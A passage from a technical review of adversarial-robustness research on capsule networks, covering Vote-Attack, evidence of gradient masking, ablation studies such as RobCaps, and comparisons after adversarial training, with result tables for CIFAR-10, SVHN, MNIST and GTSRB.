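All votes count equally, so there are no coupling coefficients to compute and no rounds to repeat. This works because each primary capsule makes a separate vote for each class, which gives the attacker a rough class score before routing begins. Combined with PGD, one iteration goes as follows:

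1. The attacker runs the current image through the convolutional layers and the vote matrices. In the CIFAR-10 network, this produces 1,024 votes for each of the ten classes, with 16 numbers per vote.
2. For each class, the attacker averages the 1,024 votes, squashes the average and takes the logarithm of its length.
3. Softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities, from which the attacker computes the cross-entropy loss for the correct class.
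4. The gradient of this loss passes back through the squashing function, the average, the vote matrices and the convolutional layers to the pixels.
5. The attacker uses this gradient for an ordinary PGD step.

After the last iteration, the attacker shows the image to the complete network, including routing. The attack succeeds only if that network answers wrongly.

This attack works even though the attacker optimises something other than the network's real output. Routing starts from equal weights, so its first round combines the votes in the same proportions as the plain average, and later rounds give more weight to votes that agree with the leading class's output. In the earlier two-capsule example, both capsules voted $(2,0)$ for class A, while their votes for class B were $(0,2)$ and $(0,-1)$. Suppose an attack shortens both votes for A to $(0.8,0)$ and reverses the second capsule's vote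 for B to $(0,1)$. After averaging and squashing, A has length 0.39 and B has length 0.69. Three rounds of routing widen B's lead, changing the lengths to 0.07 and 0.87.

A class that leads in the plain average of the votes is not guaranteed to win after routing. With a thousand votes and ten classes, routing might still select a class that was behind, and the attack would then fail even though it had changed the average as intended.

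### Results on two matched networks

Gu and colleagues built the capsule network by replacing the final layers of ResNet-18 with primary capsules, votes and dynamic routing. They trained both networks with the same settings for 80 passes through the data and averaged the results over five runs. On unaltered images, the two networks were almost equally accurate on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, ResNet-18 reached 94.46% and the capsule network 94.16%.

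The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047, or about 12 brightness steps, on SVHN. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack had an $L_2$ budget of 1.0. The Momentum Iterative Method is a version of BIM that carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The table gives the accuracy that remained, in per cent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10: capsules, output attacked | CIFAR-10: capsules, votes attacked | SVHN: ResNet-18 | SVHN: capsules, output attacked | SVHN: capsules, votes attacked |
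|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6 | 44.55 | 26.21 | 14.57 | 58.32 | 49.16 |
| BIM | 0.15 | 24.43 | 8.12 | 2.9 | 50.25 | 31.46 |
| Momentum | 0 | 21.69 | 9.20 | 0.06 | 40.09 | 14.22 |
| PGD | 0 | 17.3 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 26.55 | 20.83 | 3.05 | 45.76 | 39.31 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.24 | 18.91 | 6.66 | 2.16 | 44.29 | 27.94 |

Attacking the votes worked better than attacking the output in all twelve comparisons. Under PGD, it removed 72% of the capsule network's apparent lead on CIFAR-10 and 77% on SVHN. Under FGSM on the output alone, the capsule network led by 28 points on CIFAR-10 and 44 points on SVHN. PGD on the votes shows that its true lead within these $L_\infty$ budgets was at most 4.83 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.11 points on SVHN.

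Targeting the votes doesn't make up for a weak attack method. FGSM on the votes left 49.16% accuracy on SVHN, six times as much as PGD did. BIM ran for only 10 iterations and PGD for 50, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that BIM had not converged. They give no result for a longer PGD run on these networks, so PGD might not have converged either.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which aimed at a random wrong class, PGD succeeded 99.97% of the time against ResNet-18, 65.94% against the capsule network's output and 75.35% against its votes. On SVHN, the rates were 99.78%, 68.94% and 91.68%. The capsule network had a larger advantage over ResNet-18 against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones, at least on CIFAR-10. It could be harder to push towards a specific class, or the attack may still not be finding perturbations that would work.

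Small shifts and rotations of the test images removed most of the capsule network's remaining accuracy under attack. When Gu and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 images by two pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, the network classified 86.09% correctly without an attack and 1.15% under PGD on the votes.

The original CapsNet did no better. Gu and colleagues trained it on MNIST and attacked it on affNIST, a set of rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 0.48% when PGD attacked the output and to zero when it attacked the votes. Under FGSM, accuracy was 15.61% when the attack targeted the output and 10.43% when it targeted the votes, compared with 10.18% for a conventional CNN. Attacking the votes instead of the output therefore cut the capsule network's lead under FGSM from about five percentage points to a quarter of a point.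 Before the attack, it had been 13 points more accurate than the CNN on these digits.

### Computing time

Leaving out routing also makes an attack faster, though how much faster depends on the attack. These are the average times per CIFAR-10 image on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | Capsules, output attacked | Capsules, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 ms | 17 ms | 15 ms |
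| PGD | 325 ms | 472 ms | 415 ms |
| DeepFool | 187 ms | 608 ms | 295 ms |
| Carlini-Wagner | 409 ms | 613 ms | 448 ms |

On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, PGD takes about 79 minutes to attack the capsule network's outputs and 69 minutes to attack its votes. The same attack on ResNet-18 takes 54 minutes. Vote-Attack therefore saves 10 of the 25 extra minutes needed to attack the capsule network. Computing the votes presumably accounts for most of the other 15.

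### How the votes change under attack

Gu and colleagues compared each vote's direction with that of the corresponding output capsule to see how an attack gets past routing. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A vote with a positive cosine supports the class, one with a negative cosine opposes it, and one with a cosine near zero has almost no effect. For each range of cosines, they recorded the share of votes in that range, the votes' average length and the average weight that routing gave them.

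On unaltered images, most votes for the correct class had positive cosines. After PGD on the output, most of the cosines clustered around zero, much as they would for random directions in 16 dimensions, where cosines typically lie within about 0.25 of zero. The votes had lost their common direction rather than simply reversing. The votes for the strongest wrong class became longer, and routing gave them more weight.

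Vote-Attack left fewer positive and more negative votes for the correct class than the attack on the output did. For the strongest wrong class, it further increased both the length and the weight of the votes where the cosine was close to 1.

This is evidence against the idea that routing protects the network by filtering out inconsistent votes. An attacker who can compute gradients produces votes that agree on the wrong class, and routing strengthens them because it is designed to strengthen votes that agree.

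### Does routing mask the gradient?

Gu and colleagues conjecture that ordinary attacks fail because of routing, which they regard as the main difference between the two networks. The improvement in all twelve comparisons supports this, and so does routing's looped structure. Athalye and colleagues list looped computation as one source of obfuscated gradients, because a loop that feeds its result back into itself is equivalent to a very deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode.

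*Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) describes a related training problem in networks with several dynamic routing layers. Each routing layer multiplies the gradient by coupling coefficients that are often around 0.1 or smaller, so the gradient that reached the first convolutional layer was too small for the network to learn. But Gu and colleagues' network has only one routing layer, and PGD uses only the gradient's signs, which uniform shrinkage would not change. To explain PGD's failure, routing would have to change the gradient's direction.

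Routing could well hinder a gradient attack, because it weights votes unequally. In the two-capsule example, after three rounds, the first capsule's vote for B has a weight of about 0.06 and the second capsule's has only 0.02, because the second vote points the wrong way. An attacker who wants B to win would benefit from turning the second vote around, but if the weights stay fixed, the gradient gives it less than half as much importance as the first, whereas Vote-Attack treats the two equally.

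A transfer test provides more direct evidence of masking. Gu and colleagues computed PGD images on several networks and measured how often each set fooled the capsule network:

| Where the attacker computed the images | Success rate on the capsule network |
|---|---|
| VGG-19, another CNN | 80.38% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.53% |
| The capsule network's output | 46.43% |
| The capsule network's votes | 55.34% |

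Attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the capsule network far more often than attacks that used the capsule network's own gradients. This is one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list, and Michels and colleagues had found the same pattern with universal perturbations on SVHN. Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the ResNet-18 base that both networks share. That may be right, but it does not explain why the white-box attacks did worse. Adversarial images made with VGG-19 also fooled the capsule network more often than they fooled ResNet-18 (71.81%).

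Gu and colleagues do not define the success rate or state the budget for this test. The settings or the measure must have differed from those of the main experiment, where PGD on the output fooled the capsule network on more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. If the budget was no larger than 0.031, images from ResNet-18 alone would reduce the capsule network's accuracy to about 2.5%, roughly half its accuracy under Vote-Attack. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check that an attack adapted to a network performs better than any other, and Vote-Attack did not pass that check here.

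The transfer test also suggests that routing is only part of the explanation. Vote-Attack bypasses routing, yet it succeeded much less often than the adversarial images from ResNet-18. Either something else in the capsule network misdirects the gradient, or the average vote is a poor substitute for the network's real output.

The size of the perturbations suggests a cause outside routing. On CIFAR-10 images for which every attack succeeded, PGD changed each colour value by an average of 81% of the budget on ResNet-18. On the capsule network, the average was 56% when PGD attacked the output and 57% when it attacked the votes. If the gradient's sign flipped at random from step to step, the average would be around half the budget. PGD's steps therefore seem to have partly cancelled one another on the capsule network, and bypassing routing by attacking the votes hardly changed that.

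Vote-Attack differs from Caps-Attack in another way that makes the cause harder to identify. In the first round of routing, each vote has a weight of 0.1, so the sum of 1,024 votes is about 102 times as long as their average. Vote-Attack squashes the much shorter average, and squashing distorts short vectors less. For a vector of length $s$, the slope of the logarithmic score is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log\frac{s^2}{1+s^2} = \frac{2}{s(1+s^2)} .$$

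Suppose the sum has length 3 for the correct class and 1/3 for its rival. The slope is then 81 times as large for the rival, so the attack works almost entirely by strengthening the rival rather than weakening the correct class. Dividing both lengths by 102 reduces the ratio to about 9. Some of Vote-Attack's success may therefore come from reducing the distortion caused by squashing rather than from bypassing routing. Running Caps-Attack with a single routing round would have separated the two effects, because the weights would be equal but the sum would keep its full length. Gu and colleagues do not report this test.

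Gu and colleagues also tried two other attacks on the votes that bypass routing. Squashing each vote before averaging left 4.06% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, about the same as the main version. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses left 43.31%, making it much less effective than attacking the output with routing included, so bypassing routing is not enough to make an attack effective. They attribute the weak result to a few votes with very large losses, which dominated the gradient.

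Athalye and colleagues' Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation would have tested the conjecture more directly. It runs the real network forwards and replaces the problematic component with a simpler function only when computing the gradient, so the attacker always sees the network's true output and loss. Gu and colleagues mention this method but did not try it, because they considered several rounds of routing difficult to approximate. Vote-Attack instead replaces routing in both the forward and backward passes. For other defences, Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a component in both passes was many times less effective than replacing it only in the backward pass, or did not work at all.

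A simple version of the backward-only method would run routing normally, then treat its final weights as constants when computing the gradient. If this lowered accuracy below 17.3%, it would show that the gradient through the routing weights had weakened the attack. The combined attack might also beat Vote-Attack, since it would target the output that determines the prediction.

The graph capsule network of Gu and Tresp has no routing, yet it was even harder to fool than capsule networks with routing. This makes it less likely that iterative routing alone explains why capsule networks are hard to fool. If masking protected the graph capsule network too, something other than routing must have caused the masking.

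### The remaining gap

The capsule network was more accurate than ResNet-18 even under Vote-Attack, but Gu and colleagues declined to call it more robust because they expected stronger attacks to lower its accuracy further. They proposed looking for such attacks and for certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no permitted change to a particular image can alter the network's answer. Certificates would give a lower bound on robust accuracy.

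Their caution seems justified because the remaining lead under PGD is small, it nearly disappears when images are slightly rotated, and the transfer test suggests that Vote-Attack misses many errors. They also used Vote-Attack on adversarially trained networks and against a detector of attacked images, but neither use settles how robust an ordinarily trained capsule network is.

Vote-Attack doesn't directly apply to the matrix capsules from 2018, because they indicate the class with separate activations rather than the lengths of their votes. Gu and colleagues suggested attacking those activations instead, but left this for future work.

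No later attack appears to have lowered the Vote-Attack figures for the same kind of capsule network. Gu's dissertation, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), presents Vote-Attack as showing that capsule networks are vulnerable. Yet designers of newer capsule networks have mostly kept using standard attacks. For white-box tests, *RobCaps* (2023) uses PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and *MSPCaps* uses FGSM and BIM.

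*OrthCaps* (2024), which describes a capsule network with fewer redundant capsules and a different form of routing, reports PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with up to 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1. The new network's accuracy was 9% higher than the original CapsNet's, and the attack needed 1.72 times as many queries. The paper presents both results as evidence of robustness, but a gradient that is harder to follow would also produce them. An attack on the votes would have been an obvious check, since Vote-Attack left Gu and colleagues' network with 4.83% accuracy at less than a third of this budget, on the scale from 0 to 1.

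## Experiments that remove parts of the capsule network

If one part of a capsule network makes it hard to fool, removing that part should make the network easier to fool. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues tested this in *RobCaps* by replacing capsules with ordinary neurons in one comparison and removing dynamic routing in another. A weakness of such tests is that removing a part can change both how robust the network is and how many of its errors the attack misses. For example, removing squashing would change the classifier and also give the attacker a gradient that is easier to follow.

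### Four networks

ShallowCaps is the paper's name for the 2017 CapsNet. DeepCaps, which Jathushan Rajasegaran and colleagues published in 2019, has 13 layers. Most of them compute capsules with an ordinary convolution followed by squashing, without routing. Only two layers use dynamic routing. In one, near the end, shared weights compute a joint vote from each 3×3 block of neighbouring capsules. The other is the final layer, which has one 32-dimensional capsule per class.

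One of the other two networks is a plain CNN with the layout of DeepCaps, and the other is the ResNet-20 design that Hahn and colleagues used as a base. De Marco's master's thesis, *Capsule Networks Robustness against Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, on which the paper is based, lists their sizes and accuracy on unaltered images. GTSRB is a collection of photographs of German traffic signs.

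| Network | Layers | Parameters on CIFAR-10 (millions) | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowCaps | 3 | 112.5 | 99.18% | 95.29% | 77.32% |
| DeepCaps | 13 | 13.4 | 99.19% | 95.64% | 91.52% |
| Plain CNN | 13 | 7.6 | 99.22% | 94.73% | 91.68% |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 0.28 | 99.16% | 96.39% | 91.48% |

Clean accuracy is close enough, apart from ShallowCaps on CIFAR-10, which the researchers left out of the attacks for that reason.

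Replacing DeepCaps with the plain CNN is the closest experiment here to removing the capsules, but it changes five things at once. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, replaces squashing. An ordinary fully connected layer replaces the routed class capsules, and cross-entropy replaces the margin loss. The CNN also has no decoder and more than 40% fewer parameters. Any of these changes could explain a difference in how the two networks behave under attack.

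### The ranking under PGD depends on the data set

| Data set | Budget | DeepCaps | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

DeepCaps was far easier to fool than ResNet-20 on MNIST and far harder to fool on the other two data sets. An attack can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, so the low figures are reliable, while a better attack might lower the high ones. DeepCaps has almost no robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.05, and ResNet-20 has almost none on CIFAR-10 at 0.005. *RobCaps* doesn't report the number or size of the PGD steps in these tests, or which loss the attack maximized on the capsule networks. The CNN's high figure should be treated with the same caution as the capsule network's, as the example of the ballot classifier with its flat loss showed.

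Marchisio and colleagues attribute the reversal to the images, arguing that capsules help once the data are more complex than MNIST. ShallowCaps does not fit that explanation, because on MNIST it stayed close to ResNet-20 and overtook it at a perturbation budget of about 0.065. The collapse on simple digits is therefore specific to DeepCaps. According to De Marco, ShallowCaps also withstood PGD better than DeepCaps on GTSRB.

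The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.005 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it equals 1.3 brightness steps, about a sixth of the 8/255 that *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes as typical. DeepCaps had already fallen to about 50% at 0.003, which is less than one brightness step. Between 0.003 and 0.005 it lost roughly six points per 0.001, and at that rate it would reach zero near 0.011. The decline may well slow before then, but the published curve stops at 0.01, a third of the usual budget. ResNet-20 cannot regain a meaningful lead at larger budgets, because its robust accuracy there is at most 1.41%, but it is unknown whether DeepCaps keeps any useful accuracy.

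Size could account for part of the gap. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) found that larger networks kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than smaller ones of the same type, including ResNets on CIFAR-10. DeepCaps had 49 times as many parameters as ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. But it also had 35 times as many on MNIST and did far worse there, so size cannot explain the whole pattern. The plain CNN is closer in size to DeepCaps, and its accuracy stayed below that of DeepCaps across the plotted budgets on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the capsule design, although it does not separate the effects of the five simultaneous changes.

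A later thesis from the same research group shows what can happen at larger budgets. Caramia, in *Adversarial Attacks for Convolutional Neural Networks and Capsule Networks*, compared DeepCaps with ResNet-50, a much larger CNN than ResNet-20, on chest X-rays and satellite images. DeepCaps was more accurate on unaltered images and under small perturbations, but ResNet-50 overtook it in every test. The table gives the budget at which this happened:

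| Attack | Chest X-rays | Enhanced chest X-rays | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.013 | 0.015 | not reported |
| BIM | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| PGD | 0.017 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Momentum | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.025 |

All of these budgets are below 8/255, or 0.031. The change of lead under PGD hardly matters on the satellite images, because DeepCaps had only 2.5% accuracy left at that point. It matters more on the ordinary X-rays, where PGD reduced DeepCaps to 0.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.02 but needed 0.08 to reduce ResNet-50 to the same level. The accuracies under attack are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of only 200 images, so the crossing points are approximate.

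### A Carlini-Wagner attack with ten iterations

The Carlini-Wagner attack put the capsule networks ahead on all three data sets. Marchisio and colleagues ran the targeted version on 500 images from each and reported the average $L_2$ size of the change, followed by the fooling rate, the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Network | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowCaps | 1.59 / 98.6% | 1.31 / 100% | not tested |
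| DeepCaps | 1.24 / 86.8% | 1.16 / 98.8% | 0.34 / 100% |
| Plain CNN | 0.95 / 100% | 0.59 / 100% | 0.23 / 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.94 / 100% | 0.34 / 100% | 0.12 / 100% |

*RobCaps* treats a fooling rate below 100% as a sign of robustness. But this attack has no limit on the size of the change, so any failure is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. A rate of 86.8% means that the search ended too early on 13.2% of the images. The search ran for at most ten iterations on MNIST and five on the other two data sets, far fewer than the original attack allows. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists automatic convergence checks among the reasons why AutoAttack has become a popular benchmark. Simply rerunning the attack with 100 iterations would have shown whether the remaining images were hard to attack or just needed more iterations.

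The average distances may also not be comparable between the capsule networks and the CNNs. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the attack had to push the target class's score 0.5 above that of the correct class. Capsule lengths only run from 0 to 1, so this is half the scale. For instance, capsule lengths of 0.8 and 0.3 correspond to summed votes of length 2.0 and 0.65, so the target's sum must be about three times as long. If the attack used the CNNs' raw class scores, as Carlini and Wagner's original does, a lead of 0.5 makes the target only $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable as the correct class. The attack would then have had to go much further past the decision boundary on the capsule networks than on the CNNs.

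The sizes of the changes needed to fool each network are consistent with this suspicion. Fooling DeepCaps took changes 97% larger than fooling the plain CNN on GTSRB and 48% larger on CIFAR-10, but only 31% larger on MNIST, where the extra requirement did not apply. Michels and colleagues first converted capsule lengths into scores that squashing distorts less, and found that the capsule network took smaller changes to fool than the CNN on CIFAR-10. They also used a different capsule architecture, so the scores may not be the only reason the results differ.

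On MNIST, the ranking of the two networks also depended on the attack. DeepCaps was much less robust than ResNet-20 under PGD but somewhat more robust under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both results could be correct, because the attacks change images differently and a network may resist one kind of change better than the other. PGD's budget of 0.05 on each of the 1,600 pixels in these enlarged 40×40 images allows an $L_2$ change of up to 2.0, spread over the whole image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack can concentrate a smaller total change in a few pixels.

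### Attacks transferred between the networks

Marchisio and colleagues also tested each network on adversarial images computed on the other. With PGD, images computed on ResNet-20 harmed DeepCaps more than images computed on DeepCaps harmed ResNet-20 on MNIST, while the opposite was true on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. This ranking matches the white-box results on each data set. Marchisio and colleagues do not discuss whether transferred images did more damage than white-box ones, which would have been a useful check for gradient masking.

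Carlini-Wagner images transferred poorly between the two networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 correctly classified 86.8% of the images crafted against DeepCaps, and DeepCaps correctly classified 89.2% of those crafted against ResNet-20. The gap was 1.4 points on GTSRB and only 0.4 points (two images out of 500) on MNIST. *RobCaps* counts these differences in favour of DeepCaps. However, the attack altered images more when it targeted DeepCaps, almost three times as much on CIFAR-10, so ResNet-20 was tested on the more heavily altered images.

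### DeepCaps without dynamic routing

To test routing itself, the researchers trained two more versions of DeepCaps. One used a single routing round in both routing layers, so every vote kept its equal starting weight. The other used Hahn and colleagues' self-routing in the final layer but, as De Marco explains, kept dynamic routing in the earlier one. Everything else stayed the same, including the squashing, the margin loss and the decoder, so this experiment isolates the effect of routing better than swapping in the plain CNN. Clean accuracy differed by at most about one point on any data set.

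These are the Carlini-Wagner results, again as average distance and fooling rate:

| Version of DeepCaps | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 1.24 / 86.8% | 1.16 / 98.8% | 0.34 / 100% |
| Equal weights | 1.62 / 74.0% | 1.27 / 84.11% | 0.46 / 100% |
| Self-routing in the final layer | 2.28 / 48.6% | 1.02 / 54.4% | 0.52 / 99.2% |

Wherever the networks with and without dynamic routing differed, the one without it was harder to fool by both measures. This agrees with the FGSM results of Hahn and colleagues. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that routing hides errors from the attacker, because removing routing should then have made attacks succeed more often.

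Still, the short search limits what these numbers can show. On MNIST, it failed on more than half of the images when the network used self-routing. On GTSRB, self-routing had the lowest fooling rate but also the smallest average change, which may be because the average includes only images on which the attack succeeded. Suppose four images need changes of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. If the attack succeeds on all four, the average change is 1.5 and the fooling rate is 100%. If it runs out of time on the two hardest and the average covers only successes, the average falls to 0.75 and the fooling rate to 50%, although the network is equally robust in both cases.

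The differences were much smaller under PGD. On MNIST, dynamic routing was slightly more robust than equal weights, the reverse of the Carlini-Wagner result. Self-routing helped only at perturbation budgets where accuracy had already fallen below 40%. On GTSRB, all three versions were similarly robust.

The accounts of the CIFAR-10 results conflict. *RobCaps* reports that accuracy fell faster without dynamic routing as the budget grew, which would mean that routing helped, yet it concludes from the same curves that routing does not improve classification of perturbed images. In De Marco's thesis, one passage has accuracy falling slightly faster without routing, and another has the network without routing doing slightly better at larger budgets. The PGD results therefore support the conclusion that dynamic routing made little difference, but not the large benefit from removing it that the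 Carlini-Wagner table suggests.

De Marco also looked at individual images to see what routing does when the network is wrong. Both versions mistook one image, a car that had been shifted and rotated but not attacked, for a truck. The class capsule for "truck" had a length of 0.92 with routing and 0.79 without it. Routing had strengthened the mistaken majority of votes, much as it strengthened the votes for the wrong class in Gu, Wu and Tresp's experiments. In another example, PGD with a budget of 0.03 made the routing network misclassify a digit that the equal-weights network still recognised. De Marco does not say which network was used to compute the attack. If it was the routing network, the equal-weights network's correct answer shows only that the attack did not transfer.

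Caramia kept routing in the network but bypassed it in the attack by targeting the votes, which are computed before routing. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, PGD with a budget of 0.04 reduced a shallow capsule network's accuracy to 0.19% when it attacked the output and 0.17% when it attacked the votes. Routing therefore hid almost no vulnerability from the output attack at that budget, but the remaining accuracy was too low for the comparison to show a large effect.

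*RobCaps* concludes that the benefit comes from learning features in a hierarchy of capsules, but the routing experiment does not establish this. It makes routing a less likely explanation, but squashing, the margin loss, the decoder, the vote weights or the network's size could still explain the benefit. *OrthCaps* cannot rule out any of these, because it changes the routing and also suppresses capsules with short vectors, which it treats as noise.

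### Component tests without gradient attacks

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) is the most thorough study of the network's separate parts. Despite its title, it includes no gradient attacks. Gu, Tresp and Hu left out adversarial robustness because new attacks and defences kept superseding one another, which made a solid conclusion difficult. They tested three other abilities that Sabour and colleagues had claimed for capsules: recognising the transformed digits of affNIST, separating overlapping digits, and representing properties such as slant in a few interpretable numbers.

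They changed five components one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each component added to or took from accuracy:

| Component | Alternative | Transformed digits | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | equal weights | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| Separate vote matrices for each capsule | shared matrices | −13.1 | +6.8 |
| Squashing | none | +13.1 | +6.0 |
| Margin loss | cross-entropy | −1.1 | +2.1 |
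| Decoder for the correct class | no decoder | +0.1 | +3.1 |

The columns start from different versions of the network, and the differences of 1.1 and 0.1 points are smaller than the spread between training runs. Even so, routing and separate vote matrices clearly hurt performance on one task and help on the other. On the third task, routing made the representation less compact because rotating the digit affected more of the capsule's numbers. A component's effect can change sign between two tests without an attacker, so its effect under PGD can't be predicted from either column.

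The baseline results are more relevant to gradient attacks, as a warning about comparisons. In the 2017 paper, the CNN scored 66% on the transformed digits and CapsNet scored 79%. Gu, Tresp and Hu then built a CNN from CapsNet's own two convolutional layers, followed by an average over all positions and an output layer. It scored 94% with fewer parameters, at the same accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits. Most of the apparent advantage of capsules on this task had come from the choice of CNN. A gradient-attack study that uses only one kind of CNN could be misleading in the same way, and in *RobCaps* the plain CNN and ResNet-20 differed considerably under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

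Resistance to geometric changes also predicts resistance to gradient attacks poorly. ResNet-20 was more accurate than DeepCaps on transformed traffic signs (89.75% versus 84.14%) but 31 percentage points less accurate under PGD on the same data set. ShallowCaps handled transformed signs worse than DeepCaps but withstood PGD better.

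## Comparisons after adversarial training

The networks compared so far were trained only on unaltered images, but robust classifiers are normally trained on attacked images as well. In the one experiment that trained a capsule network and a matching CNN this way, the capsule network performed as well as the CNN on CIFAR-10 and worse on SVHN.

### Training on the attacker's images

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

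$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] .$$

The attacker looks for the permitted change with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer tries to make that loss as small as possible on average (the outer minimum). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer uses PGD to approximate the solution. For each batch of images, the trainer runs a few PGD steps against the current network, then adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the resulting images correctly. With eight PGD steps, this takes about nine times as much computing as ordinary training.

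Ordinary training does not teach a network to resist small adversarial changes to its input, so a difference in robustness between two ordinarily trained networks may only reflect how each happens to interact with the attack. Adversarial training teaches both networks to correct the errors that projected gradient descent (PGD) can find, and it leaves both with enough accuracy under attack for a meaningful comparison.

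Adversarial training does not rule out gradient masking. Training uses only the loss on images that the inner attack found, and this loss can fall either because damaging changes become rarer or because the attack misses them. In the earlier example of a curved margin, FGSM with a budget of 1 produces an image that the network classifies correctly by a margin of 0.4. Training on that image would do little to correct the error halfway along the FGSM step.

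*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on FGSM images suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, and its accuracy under that attack drops to about 0%. Training on iterated attacks makes this less likely, but it also has limits. Gu and colleagues found that training a capsule network on Vote-Attack images alone was not effective. Vote-Attack bypasses routing, and they explain that the network can adapt its routing to get around the attack's changes.

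### A capsule network and a ResNet trained the same way

Gu and colleagues adversarially trained the ResNet-18 and the matching capsule network from their Vote-Attack experiments. They used eight PGD steps in training and 40 in the test. For the capsule network, they tried two versions of the training, one with attacks on the output only and one with a loss that combined attacks on the output and on the votes. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations:

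| Data set | Network and training attack | No attack | PGD on the output | PGD on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 79.45 ± 1.27 | 43.91 ± 0.62 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, output | 75.0 ± 0.04 | 45.49 ± 0.78 | 43.65 ± 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, output and votes | 76.42 ± 0.37 | 49.62 ± 0.56 | 44.12 ± 0.32 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 87.9 ± 0.08 | 36.05 ± 0.33 | – |
| SVHN | Capsules, output | 86.0 ± 0.80 | 33.40 ± 1.36 | 30.44 ± 1.08 |
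| SVHN | Capsules, output and votes | 83.89 ± 0.73 | 39.13 ± 0.96 | 34.92 ± 0.98 |

Under the strongest attack tried on each network, ResNet-18 leads the capsule network trained on output attacks by 0.26 points on CIFAR-10, which is less than either standard deviation. With vote attacks added to the training, the capsule network leads by 0.21 points, which is no more meaningful. On SVHN, ResNet-18 leads by 5.61 points, far more than the variation between runs can explain. Adding vote attacks to the training shrinks the gap to 1.13 points. The standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{(0.33^2+0.98^2)/5} = 0.46$, so ResNet-18 is probably still ahead, although this estimate is based on only five runs per network.

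Without Vote-Attack, the capsule network with the combined training would have appeared more robust than ResNet-18. Under PGD on the output, it leads by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on SVHN. Attacking the votes removes nearly all of the lead on CIFAR-10 and puts ResNet-18 ahead on SVHN. So some masking survived adversarial training, although much less than before. Switching the attack from the output to the votes lowered the capsule network's accuracy by 2 to 6 points after adversarial training, compared with 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on SVHN after ordinary training.

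The capsule network also lost more accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, falling 17.8 points after adversarial training on the output, compared with 12.7 for ResNet-18. Under the strongest attack, the capsule network trained this way kept 58% of its accuracy on unaltered images, and ResNet-18 kept 55%. On SVHN, the capsule network kept 35% and ResNet-18 kept 41%, though the capsule network kept 42% when its training included the votes. The capsule network's slight advantage on CIFAR-10 by this measure comes from its lower accuracy on unaltered images, not from higher accuracy on attacked ones.

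With ordinary training, the capsule network kept a small lead over the CNN under Vote-Attack on both data sets. None of that lead clearly survived when both networks were trained against PGD, even though the capsule network had more parameters. If capsules by themselves removed many damaging changes, one might expect part of it to survive. Adversarial training may give a CNN whatever protection the capsules had provided, or the earlier lead may have consisted of errors that Vote-Attack failed to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

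### Scaled-distance-agreement routing

The highest robust accuracies reported for a capsule network come from Peer and colleagues, who changed both the routing and the training. They wanted each active lower capsule to send most of its vote to a single higher capsule, so that the connections form a tree of parts and wholes. Dynamic routing did not produce such a tree in their tests. They attribute this to its measure of agreement, the scalar product, which can be large just because a vote is long. For example, a vote of length 20 aligned with a nearly inactive capsule of length 0.1 scores 2, while a vote of length 1 aligned with an active capsule of length 0.9 scores only 0.9.

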